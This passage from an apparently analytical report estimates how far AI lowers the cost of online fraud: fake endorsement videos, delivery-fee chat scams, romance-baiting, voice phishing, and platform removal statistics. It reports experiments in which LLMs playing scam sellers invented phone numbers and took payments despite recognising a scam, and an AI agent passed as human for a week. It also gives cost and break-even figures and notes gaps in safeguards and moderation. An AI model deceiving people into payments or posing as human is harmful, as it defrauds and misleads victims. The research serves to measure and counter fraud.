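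There is some evidence that sellers work this way. 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory* describes the marketing of Rosabella, a supplement brand. The company behind it advertised a job making ten AI videos a day from preset scripts. Independent creators make many more in return for a commission on sales, so they bear the cost of the videos that fail. A competitor is suing Rosabella's parent company, Ambrosia Brands, over invented doctors in the videos. Ambrosia responds that the complaint contains no facts showing it induced the creators' conduct.

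Evidence that this raises yield is much weaker. One creator, Harry Chang, says he earned $67,420 from a single AI video that used a script copied from another account and got 1.3 million views. Even at a generous commission of $25 a sale, that would take about 2,700 sales, or one for every 480 views, compared with one for every 5,000 in the example above. Either the video was exceptional or the figure includes other income. Chang posts videos teaching others to do the same, so he has a reason to publicise his best result and leave out his failures. Nobody seems to have published the comparison needed to measure the effect, between campaigns with few and many versions.

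Copying is a cheaper way to find a hit because someone else has already paid to test the video. Tina Kendall, who studies internet culture at Anglia Ruskin University, told the BBC that reskinning accounts typically look for videos that have already proved popular.

Cheap video also lowers what a removal costs the fraudster. Suppose a platform removes each video after 20,000 views, when it has won four customers. Replacing the video costs $50 per customer with a human presenter and $2.50 with an avatar, which brings the total cost per customer to $75 or $27.50, so removals that would ruin the first campaign barely affect the second. If the platform also closes an advertising account worth $100 with each removal, both campaigns pay another $25 per customer, and the AI campaign's cost almost doubles to $52.50. Closing accounts therefore hurts an AI campaign far more than removing videos does.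 The gap between the two campaigns is an upper limit, because a fraudster can often upload the old video again from a new account and needs a new version only where the platform recognises copies.

Removal may come too slowly to matter. SmarterArticles' *Deepfakes Did Not Steal Your Face* (2026), a blog post summarising a Guardian report, says that the American lifestyle blogger Emily Schuman found an AI-altered picture of herself advertising a weight-loss drug. She and a manager took weeks to get Meta to remove it, and a fake cosmetics ad was still running when the Guardian published. *Deepfake doctors peddling bogus cures are becoming more convincing* (Pelley, 2026) found that Canadian doctors have no clear way to get deepfakes of themselves taken down. Schuman's followers noticed the fake first, because the product seemed out of character. An invented endorser has no such followers and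 no real person to file a complaint, which may be worth more to a seller than a famous face.

### Whether viewers notice, and whether labels help

The purchase rate depends partly on whether viewers realise that the endorser is synthetic. The Star cites a February 2026 study in the *British Journal of Psychology* which found that people overestimate their ability to recognise AI-made faces. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) tested whether people's brains respond differently to AI-made and real faces. First, 169 people online rated AI-made faces for how artificial they looked, and the researchers kept only the faces on which the raters largely agreed. They then showed AI-made and real faces to 30 people while recording their brain activity and eye movements. Each face carried a label saying that AI had made it, a label saying that a human had,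 or no label. The three measured brain responses were the same for AI-made and real faces, but the labels affected how people looked at the pictures. These results may not apply to shoppers watching a sales video, because the study was small and used still faces.

Regulators have relied heavily on labels. New York passed the first American law requiring advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers", due to take effect in June 2026. Meta says it labels AI-generated content, but The Star found that only some of Rosabella's AI-made videos on TikTok carried a label.

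Experiments suggest that an "AI" label on its own does little to reduce persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 British adults each had a short conversation with a chatbot that tried to change their mind about one of 60 policy issues. A prominent notice that they were talking to an AI made practically no difference, and opinions moved by 13.1 points. When the notice also disclosed the chatbot's instructions and that it was trying to persuade them, the shift fell to 6.3 points. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found a similar result for written messages, which were about equally persuasive whether they were attributed to an AI, attributed to a human expert or left unlabeled.

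Both studies measured opinions about policy. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) comes closer to fraud because its participants chose products in an online shop with a chatbot's help. Some received a warning that the chatbot would promote certain products, and saw a "Sponsored" label on those products throughout. The paper concludes that such disclosures are not enough to protect shoppers. People whom the chatbot had steered stood by their choices as often as people it had not tried to persuade.

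None of these experiments used a video endorser, so applying them here is guesswork. If disclosing the intent to sell halved the purchase rate, as it halved the shift in opinion, advertising would cost $50 per customer instead of $25. A fake shop that keeps $35 an order after refunds and laundering fees would then lose money on every sale. But fraudsters won't add that disclosure themselves, and a platform that knew enough about an ad to add it could remove the ad instead.

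## Estimating the cost of a scam conversation

One endorsement video can reach thousands of viewers, but a scripted conversation needs new words for every target, so AI text should save the most here. The quantity to estimate is

cost per payer = (chat + account ÷ chats per account) ÷ conversion rate

Chat is the cost of holding one conversation, and account is the cost of the profile the scammer uses. The formula excludes launderers' fees and refunds.

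### A delivery-fee scam run by ten models

The best current figure for the chat comes from Squire, of the security company F-Secure, who had ten widely available LLMs play the seller in the free-furniture scam described at the start. If the buyer hesitated to send the $70 delivery fee in advance, the seller could ask for $35 upfront and $35 on delivery. Squire did not use the word "scam" in the instructions or try to disable the models' safeguards.

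The same model also played the buyer, who came in four types. The credulous buyer only needed to know where to send the money. The "progressive" buyer also wanted delivery within a day or two and terms that stayed the same. The cautious buyer disliked paying in advance but would accept some reassurance, such as paying half. The guarded buyer would not send money to a stranger without some sign that the person could be found again, such as a phone number, a full name or a profile with a history. Each model held 30 conversations with each type of buyer, for a total of 1,200.

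The buyer sent money in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%), usually by the seller's third message. In 196 the seller refused to go on or warned the buyer, and in 188 it agreed to take payment only on delivery. The buyer walked away in 74, and the other five were inconclusive. A human coder who could not see the automatic labels agreed with them on 92 of 100 conversations.

The models differed widely. Costs in the table are upper limits and cover both the seller's and the buyer's side.

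| Model | Paid, of 120 | Guarded buyer paid, of 30 | Seller refused or warned | Seller agreed to payment on delivery | Cost per chat | Cost per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 104 | 15 | 1 | 2 | 0.1¢ | 0.1¢ |
| GLM-5.3 | 102 | 12 | 0 | 10 | 0.4¢ | 0.4¢ |
| Kimi K3 | 99 | 19 | 13 | 4 | 3.2¢ | 3.8¢ |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 92 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.2¢ | 0.3¢ |
| GPT-6.1 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 29 | 4.1¢ | 5.4¢ |
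| Qwen 3.8 | 89 | 1 | 0 | 12 | 0.3¢ | 0.4¢ |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78 | 0 | 0 | 41 | 1.7¢ | 2.6¢ |
| Muse Spark | 58 | 0 | 55 | 1 | 1.6¢ | 3.4¢ |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 | 0 | 7 | 88 | 2.8¢ | 13.3¢ |
| Grok 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 120 | 0 | 0.8¢ | None paid |
| All | 737 | 50 | 196 | 188 | 1.5¢ | 2.5¢ |

In conversations where the seller did not refuse or give a warning, the first three types of buyer paid 87% to 92% of the time, and the guarded buyer paid 21% of the time. Offering to split the fee did not help with the guarded buyer, who objected to paying a stranger rather than to the amount. Sonnet, GPT and Opus nearly always gave in and agreed to payment on delivery. Nemotron and Qwen mostly stuck to their terms until the buyer left. Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM made up a name or a phone number. Kimi gave the guarded buyer a phone number in 16 conversations, and the buyer paid in all 16.

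The experiment took place entirely in chat, so buyers couldn't ring the number. A real guarded buyer who rang it would reach nobody unless the scammer had paid for a working line and for a person or software to answer it. A profile with a history also costs money. To convince buyers who check what they are told, the scammer therefore still has to pay for things that an LLM doesn't supply.

In 472 conversations, the seller's reasoning or messages showed that it had recognised a possible scam, and in 133 of those it took the money anyway. Claude Sonnet sometimes reasoned that the deal was honest because it intended to deliver the furniture, which did not exist. Opus rarely refused but turned 88 of its 120 conversations into honest sales, so refusal counts alone would have missed most of what protected its buyers.

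These differences barely affect a scammer's costs, because a scammer can choose the cheapest model that will run the scam. The four cheapest (DeepSeek, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM) obtained payment in 387 of 480 conversations and cost at most $1.20 altogether, or about a third of a cent per payment. Opus cost about 40 times as much, but its 13 cents per payment is still trivial compared with a $70 fee. A safeguard in one model stops fraud only to the extent that scammers can't switch to another.

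### From simulated buyers to real ones

The payment rate cannot be used as p, the conversion rate among real people, because Squire told the buyers to want the furniture and that they were in a simulation. The buyers were also sometimes gullible in ways that people are not. In one conversation, Muse played both seller and buyer. The seller broke off to warn the buyer about a common scam, but the buyer mistook the warning for an attempt to hijack its instructions, ignored it and paid.

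The rate used below, one payment per 1,000 chats, is an assumption, because nobody knows the real rate. A Reuters special report, *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, says the success rate of criminals' phishing messages is impossible to know. The nearest figure it gives is that 5.8% of the test scam emails that companies sent their own staff succeeded, but falling for a test email is much easier than sending a stranger $70.

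At that rate, a scammer spends $15 on 1,000 chats, at 1.5 cents each, to collect one $70 fee. Counting only token costs, the scam breaks even when about one chat in 4,700 ends in payment. With DeepSeek, tokens would cost at most $1 per payer, and the break-even rate would be about one in 70,000. With GPT, they would cost $41 per payer, and the break-even rate would be one in 1,700.

The income estimate is a little too high. Nearly all the cautious buyers paid only after the seller offered to split the fee. If all the cautious buyers sent $35 and everyone else sent $70, the average payment was about $59, which changes the break-even rate for token costs to one in 3,900.

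The 1.5-cent estimate could be too high or too low. It includes the buyer's side, which a real scammer would not pay for, and many real enquirers would drop out after a message or two. But a hesitant person might exchange dozens of messages, and the cost of a chat grows faster than its length because the model has to process the earlier messages again before each reply.

### Adding accounts and payment handling

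Squire's experiment left out marketplace accounts and moving money. Suppose the platform closes each account after 50 chats, and each account costs $1.24, the price of a verified American Facebook account from the less reliable of the two providers discussed earlier. Suppose also that launderers and refunds take 30% of the fee. The person in this comparison earns $6 an hour and spends ten minutes on each chat.

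| Cost per payer, at one payer in 1,000 chats | Person | LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | $1,000.00 | $15.00 |
| Accounts (20) | $24.80 | $24.80 |
| Launderers and refunds | $21.00 | $21.00 |
| Total | $1,045.80 | $60.80 |
| Profit on a $70 fee | −$975.80 | $9.20 |
| Payers needed to break even | 1 in 48 | 1 in 1,230 |

With the LLM, the scam needs only about 1/26 as many payers to be viable. It breaks even at one payer in 4,700 if tokens are the only cost, but at one in 1,230 when other costs are included, since tokens are only a quarter of the total. If tokens were free, the scam would still need one payer in about 2,000.

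Accounts now affect the scam's profit more than conversation does. If the platform closed each account after 25 chats instead of 50, the $9.20 profit would become a loss of $15.60. If buyers would only deal with an established account and one cost $20, the scam would need one payer in every 118 chats to break even, ten times as many payers as with the $1.24 account. Payment accounts can also fail, and one that costs $100 to replace and lasts for ten victims adds $10 per payer, enough to turn the profit into a loss.

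Scale is another obstacle. At a profit of $9.20 per payer, a scammer who wants to earn $1,000 a month needs about 109,000 chats from about 2,200 accounts, and enough people must answer the listings. If one chat in 100 ended in payment, the profit would be $45 per payer and the scammer would need only about 2,200 chats from 44 accounts. An LLM that made real buyers somewhat more likely to pay would therefore be worth much more to a scammer than a cheaper one.

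### Romance-baiting and coerced labour

The best evidence of how much labour a conversation scam uses comes from Gressel and colleagues' study of romance-baiting, in which scammers befriend people online and then steer them into fake investments. The researchers interviewed five victims and 145 insiders, most of whom had been trafficked into scam compounds. Workers first contact strangers and drop the unpromising ones, then build trust with the rest over weeks or months. Finally, senior staff take over to extract the money.

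In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the first two stages, which consist almost entirely of scripted text. The other 13% handled the final stage, along with strategy, money laundering and technical systems. These figures come from floor plans drawn by trafficking victims and from staffing data confirmed by human resources.

The 87% figure is a share of people, and it would equal s, the share of cost that AI can cut, only if everyone cost the same and there were no other expenses. If s were 87%, AI could make the scam up to 7.7 times cheaper, but many of the people doing the chatting in these compounds are captives who receive little or no pay.

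An invented example shows how much the two shares can differ. Both columns describe an operation with 261 chat workers and 39 senior staff. In the first, everyone earns $1,000 a month. In the second, the operation spends $300 a month to house, feed and guard each chat worker and pays senior staff $5,000 each.

| Monthly cost | Everyone paid the same | Coerced chat workers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat workers | $261,000 | $78,300 |
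| Senior staff | $39,000 | $195,000 |
| Rent, protection, accounts and other costs | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Total | $500,000 | $473,300 |
| Chat workers' share | 52% | 17% |

With coerced workers, free AI conversation could cut the total cost by at most 17%. Even that may overstate the saving, because compounds also collect ransoms for their captives. If a tenth of the chat workers left each month and their families paid $3,000 for each, the ransoms would bring in almost as much as the whole chat workforce costs. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, told WIRED that the syndicates may not yet feel pressure to automate, since they get free labour and are also paid for the people.

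Insiders' claim that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for an LLM through a provider's interface is doubtful at today's prices. Suppose a captive costs $10 a day and sends 600 messages. The seller would send about that many in 200 of Squire's typical conversations, which would cost $3 on average and 20 cents with DeepSeek. A relationship that lasts weeks costs more per message, because the model has to be given the earlier messages or a summary of them. But even at ten times the cost per message, DeepSeek would cost only $2 a day. The insiders gave their answers in 2024 and 2025, and may have been thinking of more expensive models or of the cost of building the system.

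All 34 insiders the researchers asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said their operations used ChatGPT daily, mostly to translate, polish and draft replies. Some operations were testing ways for one worker to chat with more victims at once. None of the insiders reported that a model was running the trust-building stage alone, and all 145 insiders said senior people handle the final extraction.

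Automation might help a syndicate more by reducing its risk than by reducing its upkeep. Erin West, a former prosecutor who leads an anti-scam organisation, told WIRED that compounds are easy to spot and that the same work could move to a two-bedroom apartment. Such a move would raise N in the profit equation, because the operation would last longer. It would also make trafficking people for this work less profitable.

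### The seven-day trial

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could build trust on its own. They told volunteers from a university community that they were studying how people make friends online. Each volunteer texted with two partners for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One was a person the researchers had trained for six hours in scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, with added typing delays and small mistakes. Of the 32 people who started, 22 finished.

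On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten of the 22 volunteers did so for the AI and four for the human. The volunteers also gave the AI a higher average trust score, 3.78 out of 5 against 3.31, and sent it most of their messages. Only one realized without being told that a partner was an AI, but 20 of the 22 could identify which one it was after the researchers told them that one of the partners was an AI.

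The gap in compliance is six people, and the two requests differed. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the AI asked for help trying out an app it claimed to have written, which is more of a personal favour. The human partners were university staff doing this as part of their job, and were probably less practised than real scammers. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than sending someone one's savings. The trial shows that a model that is now well out of date could keep up a friendly conversation for a week, but it doesn't show that AI more than doubles p.

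Some newer models are a little less willing to pass as human. When the researchers repeated part of the test in 2026, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 admitted to being AI if the other person objected that the deception was unethical. Gemini 3.1 Pro never admitted it, and Claude kept up the pretence when someone only asked whether it was a bot. Anthropic told WIRED that the study does not reflect its current safeguards and that Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97% of the company's own romance-scam simulations. The researchers replied that those simulations probably include the request for money, whereas their test covered only the innocent-looking part before it.

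### Why a government test found limited help

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on romance scams, the impersonation of chief executives, and identity theft, using scenarios that police and policy experts helped design. In each scenario, a simulated criminal asked 12 fixed questions, from planning the fraud to expanding it. Another model graded the answers on a six-point scale for how directly a criminal could use them.

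Of 20,088 answers, 88.5% scored one or two, meaning the model refused or gave only generic information. About 5.6% contained material that was ready to use or better. The models helped more when the questions did not state a criminal purpose, and giving the pretend criminal more technical skill made little difference.

All three results can hold because the experiments tested different uses of the models. The Institute's test measured how much a fraudster could learn from a model's advice. In Squire's experiment, the model did the talking in a scam that consumer agencies have described in public for years, so there was nothing to learn. Gressel and colleagues measured whether people come to trust a model over a week of mostly innocent conversation. In the profit equation, advice lowers F for a newcomer who doesn't know how to start, and trust affects p. Automated talking lowers the cost of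 each attempt for an experienced fraudster, and it can do so even if the model's advice is poor.

That does not fully explain the discrepancy, because a message ready to send to a victim would also have scored four or higher in the Institute's test. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from wording, as Squire's instructions never stated a criminal purpose. Some comes from the choice of models. The Institute tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Meta, but none from the developers of Kimi, DeepSeek, GLM, Qwen or Nemotron. Apart from GPT, those five models took the money most readily in Squire's experiment.

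An average over 14 models also understates what a determined fraudster can get. Two of the 14 were "uncensored" models, retrained to remove their safeguards, and 22.5% of their answers were ready to use or better. The researchers acknowledge that they tried only simple ways of getting round safeguards, tested only text, and relied on experts' judgement of what an ordinary web search would turn up.

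Moderation filters also catch openly criminal text more often than friendly talk. Gressel and colleagues ran simulated scam conversations through three widely used moderation tools. One of them, Meta's Llama Guard 3, flagged 98% of the tax scams, 76% of the shopping scams and 2% of the romance-baiting conversations. All of the romance-baiting flags were for innocent content.

### Scams by voice

Speaking to a victim costs more than texting. *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024) gave the first widely cited estimate of the cost of a voice scam, using GPT-4o agents that could operate a web browser during the call. The researchers played credulous victims and ran each of five scams five times. The agents succeeded in 36% of the runs, with rates ranging from 20% for a bank transfer to 60% for stealing an email login. Many of the failures came from mishearing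 a password or username.

A successful scam cost less than 75 cents on average. Four of the five scam types cost between 12 and 28 cents. The bank transfer cost $2.51, mostly because the model had to read the code of the bank's web pages. These figures leave out the failed calls. If a failed call cost as much as a successful one of the same type, the 25 calls cost $16.35, or about $1.80 for each of the nine successes. None of these estimates include the cost of persuading a victim, because the victims had already agreed to go along.

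Another experiment from the same year included persuasion. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) put the cost of a call at about 39 cents. The synthetic voice accounted for 72% of that and the language model for only about an eighth. Each success cost between 50 cents and $1.16, depending on how much the participants knew about such scams, so between a third and three-quarters of the calls worked. A ten-minute call by a person paid $6 an hour costs $1, about 2.6 times as much as the AI call. For Squire's text chats two years later, the ratio was 67.

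Both experiments are now dated, and newer work suggests that the voices are good enough but that the margin is thin. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) had 4,100 American adults each listen to a scam call or read its transcript. Overall, 16.5% said they would or might comply, and the rate reached 36% when a cloned voice played a sister in distress. These rates are probably far above what a real caller would get, because the researchers counted "unsure" as compliance and nobody was at risk of losing money.

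Listeners rated the best synthetic voice about as human as a real one. They were suspicious of all callers, and identified human callers as human less than half the time. How persuasive the caller sounded predicted compliance better than whether the listener thought the caller was a machine.

The researchers' summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, also gives an hourly profit. A human caller paid American wages would lose $27 an hour. Of the six AI voices, three would earn between $1 and $3 an hour and the others would lose money. The researchers estimate that building such a system would cost $16,120, or 260 hours of an engineer's time, so even the most profitable voice would have to call around the clock for 226 days to recover that cost.

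That calculation assumes one line. A scammer who ran ten at once would recover the cost in about 23 days, given enough phone numbers and enough people to call. A scammer could instead buy a voice system, which Group-IB found sellers offering for $1,000 to $3,000. The most profitable voice would earn that back in two to six weeks, if the system worked as advertised.

American wages are also the wrong comparison for most phone scams. In an undated forum comment, Heiding wrote that a worker in the Philippines earning about $2 an hour would still be more profitable than the AI voices, but expected this to change in the coming years. The worker is more profitable only if a human caller brings in more than about $5 an hour before wages. A syndicate that pays its callers nothing has even less reason to switch to AI.

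For written scams, the switch seems to have happened already. Heiding says in another comment that AI is more cost-efficient at email phishing than even scammers in lower-income countries. The research behind this comment dates from 2024 and has since been published as *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026). In a test with 101 people, 54% clicked the link in a personalised email that AI had written without help. Emails by human experts had the same click rate, and an ordinary phishing email had a rate of 12%, though clicking a link takes a victim much less thought than making a payment.

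Voice agents still make mistakes on harder calls. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven commercial voice agents on 3,300 simulated customer calls to a fictional bank's card service. The agents handled 63% of the calls correctly, ranging from 43% for the worst agent to 71% for the best, though nearly every call connected. These were legitimate support calls, and the caller put pressure on the agent in about a third of them, so the benchmark measures reliability but not persuasion. A scammer loses less from an error than a bank does, because the scammer can call someone else. At a 63% success rate, each success costs about 1.6 times as much as it would with a perfect agent.

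### The forecast of a 90% fall in cost

Boston Consulting Group, which advises banks, predicts a much larger change. Wesselink, Narendra and colleagues (*Agentic AI Will Industrialize Financial Scams. Are Banks Ready?*, 2026) estimate that the cost of running scams and fraud "could fall by 90% or more" once AI agents can do the whole job without people. They expect this within a couple of years, because agents are improving quickly and freely available models catch up with the best ones within six to 12 months. They do not say which costs they counted or how they reached 90%.

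By the cost-share formula, such a fall is possible only if the work AI replaces makes up at least 90% of the total cost. Estimates of the savings so far vary widely.

| Fraud | Fall in cost from AI |
|---|---|
| Verified-purchase review | Less than 5% |
| Template-built fake shop | About 5% |
| Endorsement video, one version | Less than 4% |
| Endorsement video, 20 versions | 42% |
| Romance-baiting with coerced chat workers | At most 17% |
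| Delivery-fee chat, replacing a person on $6 an hour | 96% |

A 90% cost reduction is realistic for short text scams that now depend on paid workers, but that figure leaves out the launderer's share. If one chat in 40 ends in payment, and launderers and refunds take 30% of the $70 fee, they add 52.5 cents to the cost of each chat. The total then falls from $1.55 to 56 cents, a 64% reduction.

BCG could fairly object that its agents would do more than talk. They would also find targets, create accounts and adapt their payment requests to get past banks, so they could replace all of the labour. In the hypothetical compound with coerced workers, that raises the possible saving from 17% to 58%. The remaining costs include protection and accounts, and an operation without a compound would avoid some of them. To reach a 90% saving, agents would also have to get accounts and launder money for almost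 nothing. Platforms and banks control those steps, and no experiment described here has tested them.

BCG also expects successful scams to at least double. If costs fell by 90% and scammers kept spending the same amount, they could make ten times as many attempts. If successes only doubled, the average attempt would work a fifth as often as it does now. That is plausible if the extra messages reach the same people again or if banks respond, but BCG does not give a conversion rate for either date.

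## Checking the estimates against platform reports

The estimates imply that fake reviews on open sites and fraudulent ads should have multiplied, because AI cuts the cost of a review to a little over a third of what it was and cheap video lets a fraudster try many more ads. Attempts to open accounts that require identity papers should have grown less, because such an account costs about as much as before unless forged papers pass the checks. Platforms see these volumes directly, and most large ones publish transparency reports on what they removed or blocked in a given period.

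### What a removal count measures

A removal count is the product of three numbers:

removals = items submitted × prevalence × detection rate

Prevalence is the true share of items that are fraudulent, and the detection rate is the share of fraudulent items that the platform catches. Suppose a site receives 100 million reviews in each of two years, and its removals double from 3 million to 6 million.

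| | Year 1 | Year 2, if fraud doubled | Year 2, if detection improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews submitted | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| Prevalence | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Detection rate | 30% | 30% | 75% |
| Removed | 3 million | 6 million | 6 million |
| Fakes left online | 7 million | 14 million | 2 million |

Shoppers see twice as many fakes in one version of the second year and less than a third as many in the other, but the site would publish the same number in both cases.

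The number of items a platform blocks or removes can also change because users submit more or less, even if fraud and detection stay the same. Google Maps blocked or removed 55 million reviews in 2020, 20 million fewer than in 2019. Google's *A look at how we tackle fake and fraudulent contributed content* attributes the drop to people going out less and writing fewer reviews.

Cheap text also inflates submissions, because a fraudster whose fake review is blocked on arrival can have an LLM reword it for a cent and try again. A fraudster who needs ten attempts to get one review published adds nine to the removal count, so removals can rise even if the numbers of fraudsters and published fakes stay the same.

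Policy changes also affect these counts. Google blocked or removed 206.5 million ads for misrepresentation in 2023. After a wave of deepfake ads impersonating public figures late that year, it changed its policy so that it could suspend the advertisers behind them more quickly. In 2024 the misrepresentation count fell to 146.9 million, according to PPC Land's *Google's AI-powered defense suspended 39 million advertiser accounts*, perhaps partly because a suspended advertiser cannot submit more ads. In 2025 it rose to 421.5 million. Comparing only the last two years therefore shows the count nearly tripling, although it roughly doubled over the whole period.

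The formula also assumes that every removal was correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision, the share of removals that were correct, at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so about eight or nine removals in every hundred were mistakes. Earlier in the year, Meta had described its mistakes as less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Both figures can be true because the second is a share of all content, not just removals. Neither figure is specific to scams.

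### The latest figures

Most of the latest reports cover 2025, including Google's *New ways we’re protecting businesses on Maps* and *2025 Ads Safety Report*, Yelp's annual report, Amazon's *Trustworthy Shopping Experience Report* (2026) and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The Trustpilot figures, from TechInformed's *Trustpilot tackles review bombing with AI*, are a year older. So are those from Tripadvisor (2025), which reports only every two years. TikTok Shop's numbers, from Social Media Today, cover the first half of 2025. Amazon's count of blocked seller accounts comes from its *Brand Protection Report* for 2023, because the broader report that replaced it contains no such count.

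| Items | Period | Removed or blocked | Share of submissions | Caught early | AI-made, counted separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps reviews | 2025 | 292 million | Up to 23% | "Vast majority" before anyone saw them (2024) | – |
| Amazon reviews | 2025 | "Hundreds of millions" | – | Count covers only blocked reviews | – |
| Yelp reviews | 2025 | About 2.4 million | 11% | – | Nearly 500,000 |
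| Trustpilot reviews | 2024 | 4.5 million | 7.4% | – | – |
| Tripadvisor reviews | 2024 | 2.7 million | 8.7% | – | 214,000 |
| Google scam-related ads | 2025 | 602 million | – | Over 99% before anyone saw them (all ads) | – |
| Meta scam ads | 2025 | 159 million | – | 92% before anyone reported them | – |
| TikTok Shop listings | First half of 2025 | 70 million | – | 99.5% before reaching customers | – |
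| TikTok Shop seller applications | First half of 2025 | 1.4 million | – | All, by definition | – |
| Amazon seller accounts | 2023 | 700,000 | – | All, by definition | – |

The review sites' shares can't be used to rank the sites by honesty because the sites count different things. Google counts every review that breaks its rules, while Trustpilot and Tripadvisor count fakes. Yelp's 11% includes every review removed because Yelp closed the account that posted it.

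The early-catch figures are less impressive than they look. Google says that, of the ads it blocked or removed, it stopped over 99% before anyone saw them, but a heading in the same report describes this as 99% of all policy-violating ads. To support the heading, Google would need to know how many bad ads it missed. A platform that blocked 99 scam ads on arrival, removed one later and never noticed another 100 could still report a 99% success rate. Modern Retail's *TikTok Shop outlines its safety playbook for Black Friday and Cyber Monday* (2025) reports a figure of 99.5% for TikTok, which has the same weakness if it counts only the listings that TikTok detected. Meta's 92% is weaker still, since millions of people can see an ad before anyone reports it.

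### How much of it AI wrote

Only Yelp and Tripadvisor give a separate count for AI. Yelp's figure is about 2.3% of the reviews it received in 2025, and Tripadvisor's is 0.7% for 2024. Yelp's figure is close to the 3% that two outside detection companies found on other sites, which mildly supports both estimates.

AI-written reviews make up a small part of what the two sites reject. Yelp removed or hid 28% of its 22 million reviews, about 6.2 million, and suspected AI reviews were 8% of those. On Tripadvisor, the number of suspected AI reviews was equal to 8% of the number of fraudulent reviews. The share of fraudulent reviews written by AI is probably smaller, because most AI-written reviews come from ordinary travellers polishing their prose, as Foley, speaking for Tripadvisor, told CNBC. The detectors also miss some AI text, so the true share is higher than these counts show. AI could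 have written most of the rejected reviews only if the sites overlooked more than four-fifths of the AI text in them.

Tripadvisor found more fraud of an older kind than AI-generated reviews. Owners, staff or other people connected to a business wrote 54% of the fake reviews to boost its ranking. Tripadvisor also linked 360,000 removed reviews to schemes that reward employees for positive reviews, well above its count of AI-generated reviews.

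### Growth since 2022

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps reviews removed | About 117 million | 170 million | 240 million | 292 million |
| Yelp accounts closed | 77,400 | 278,600 | 551,200 | 1.3 million |
| Google ads removed for misrepresentation | – | 206.5 million | 146.9 million | 421.5 million |
| Google scam-related ads removed | – | – | 415 million | 602 million |
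| Google advertiser accounts suspended, all reasons | – | 12.7 million | 39.2 million | 24.9 million |
| TikTok Shop listings rejected, half-year | – | 37 million | 50 million | 70 million |
| TikTok Shop seller applications declined, half-year | – | 2 million | 1.6 million | 1.4 million |
| Amazon seller accounts blocked | 800,000 | 700,000 | – | – |

TikTok's figures are for the second halves of 2023 and 2024 and the first half of 2025.

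Counts of things that fraudsters can produce without showing identity documents have mostly risen. Removals on Google Maps are about 2.5 times their 2022 level, based on Google's *How machine learning keeps contributed content helpful*, which reports that the 2023 total was over 45% higher than the year before. But whether growth appears to have sped up or slowed since 2022 depends on the base year. Removals more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, before ChatGPT, and annual growth has since slowed from 45% to 41% to 22%. Measured from 2019, before the pandemic, growth rose from about 16% a year up to 2022 to 36% a year afterwards.

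The rise in Yelp's account closures is weaker evidence of AI at work than it looks. Yelp closed 17 times as many accounts in 2025 as Localogy's *Yelp Exposes Investment in Platform Trust & Safety* reported for 2022, but over 889,800 of them belonged to airline phone-support scams, which plant fake customer-service numbers for travellers to ring. Without them, Yelp closed about 420,000 accounts, fewer than its total for 2024. The same scams may explain why Yelp removed 11% of reviews in 2025, compared with 3% in 2024 according to Yelp. The increase is about 1.8 million reviews, or two for each phone-support account.

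Seller accounts show no such growth. Amazon blocked 6 million attempts to open seller accounts in 2020, 2.5 million in 2021 and 800,000 in 2022. It attributes the decline to its vetting, including video calls with applicants, which it says deters fraudsters from trying. Amazon and Google both present their counts as signs of success, although Amazon's is falling and Google's is rising. TikTok Shop declined 30% fewer applications in the first half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023. It admitted more than 6 million sellers in that earlier period, according to ChannelX's *TikTok Shop blocks 2m sellers and 37m products* (2024).

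Declined applications should have surged if cheap synthetic documents had made it easy to apply in bulk, but forgeries good enough to pass would not appear among them. In the first half of 2025, TikTok removed about 700,000 sellers it had already admitted, up from the 450,000 that TikTok (2024) reported for the previous half-year. More bad sellers may be getting in, or TikTok may have become better at finding them. Bad sellers can also get in without forgery. In 2025, Chinese police working with Amazon detained 151 brokers for recruiting or deceiving real people into opening seller accounts in their own names.

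The number of listings TikTok rejected nearly doubled, but most were for counterfeit or unsafe goods rather than from shops that never deliver. TikTok attributes the rise to new markets, more sellers and more spending on detection, according to MediaPost's *The Ins And Outs Of Brand IP Security, According To TikTok Shop*.

The ratio of items to accounts is more informative than either count alone. Google removed about 83 scam-related ads for every scam account it suspended in 2024 and about 150 in 2025. On Google Maps, removed reviews per restricted account rose from 267 in 2024 to 373 in 2025. Google's *New ways AI helps keep business information trustworthy* gives the 2024 Maps figures. Both ratios would rise if content became cheaper while accounts stayed scarce, because each account would carry more content before it closed. The ratios are crude, since many removed items come from accounts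 that Google never restricted, and they cover only one year of change. Faster blocking would also raise them by prompting more retries, and Google says it now reviews most ads of one common type as soon as an advertiser submits them.

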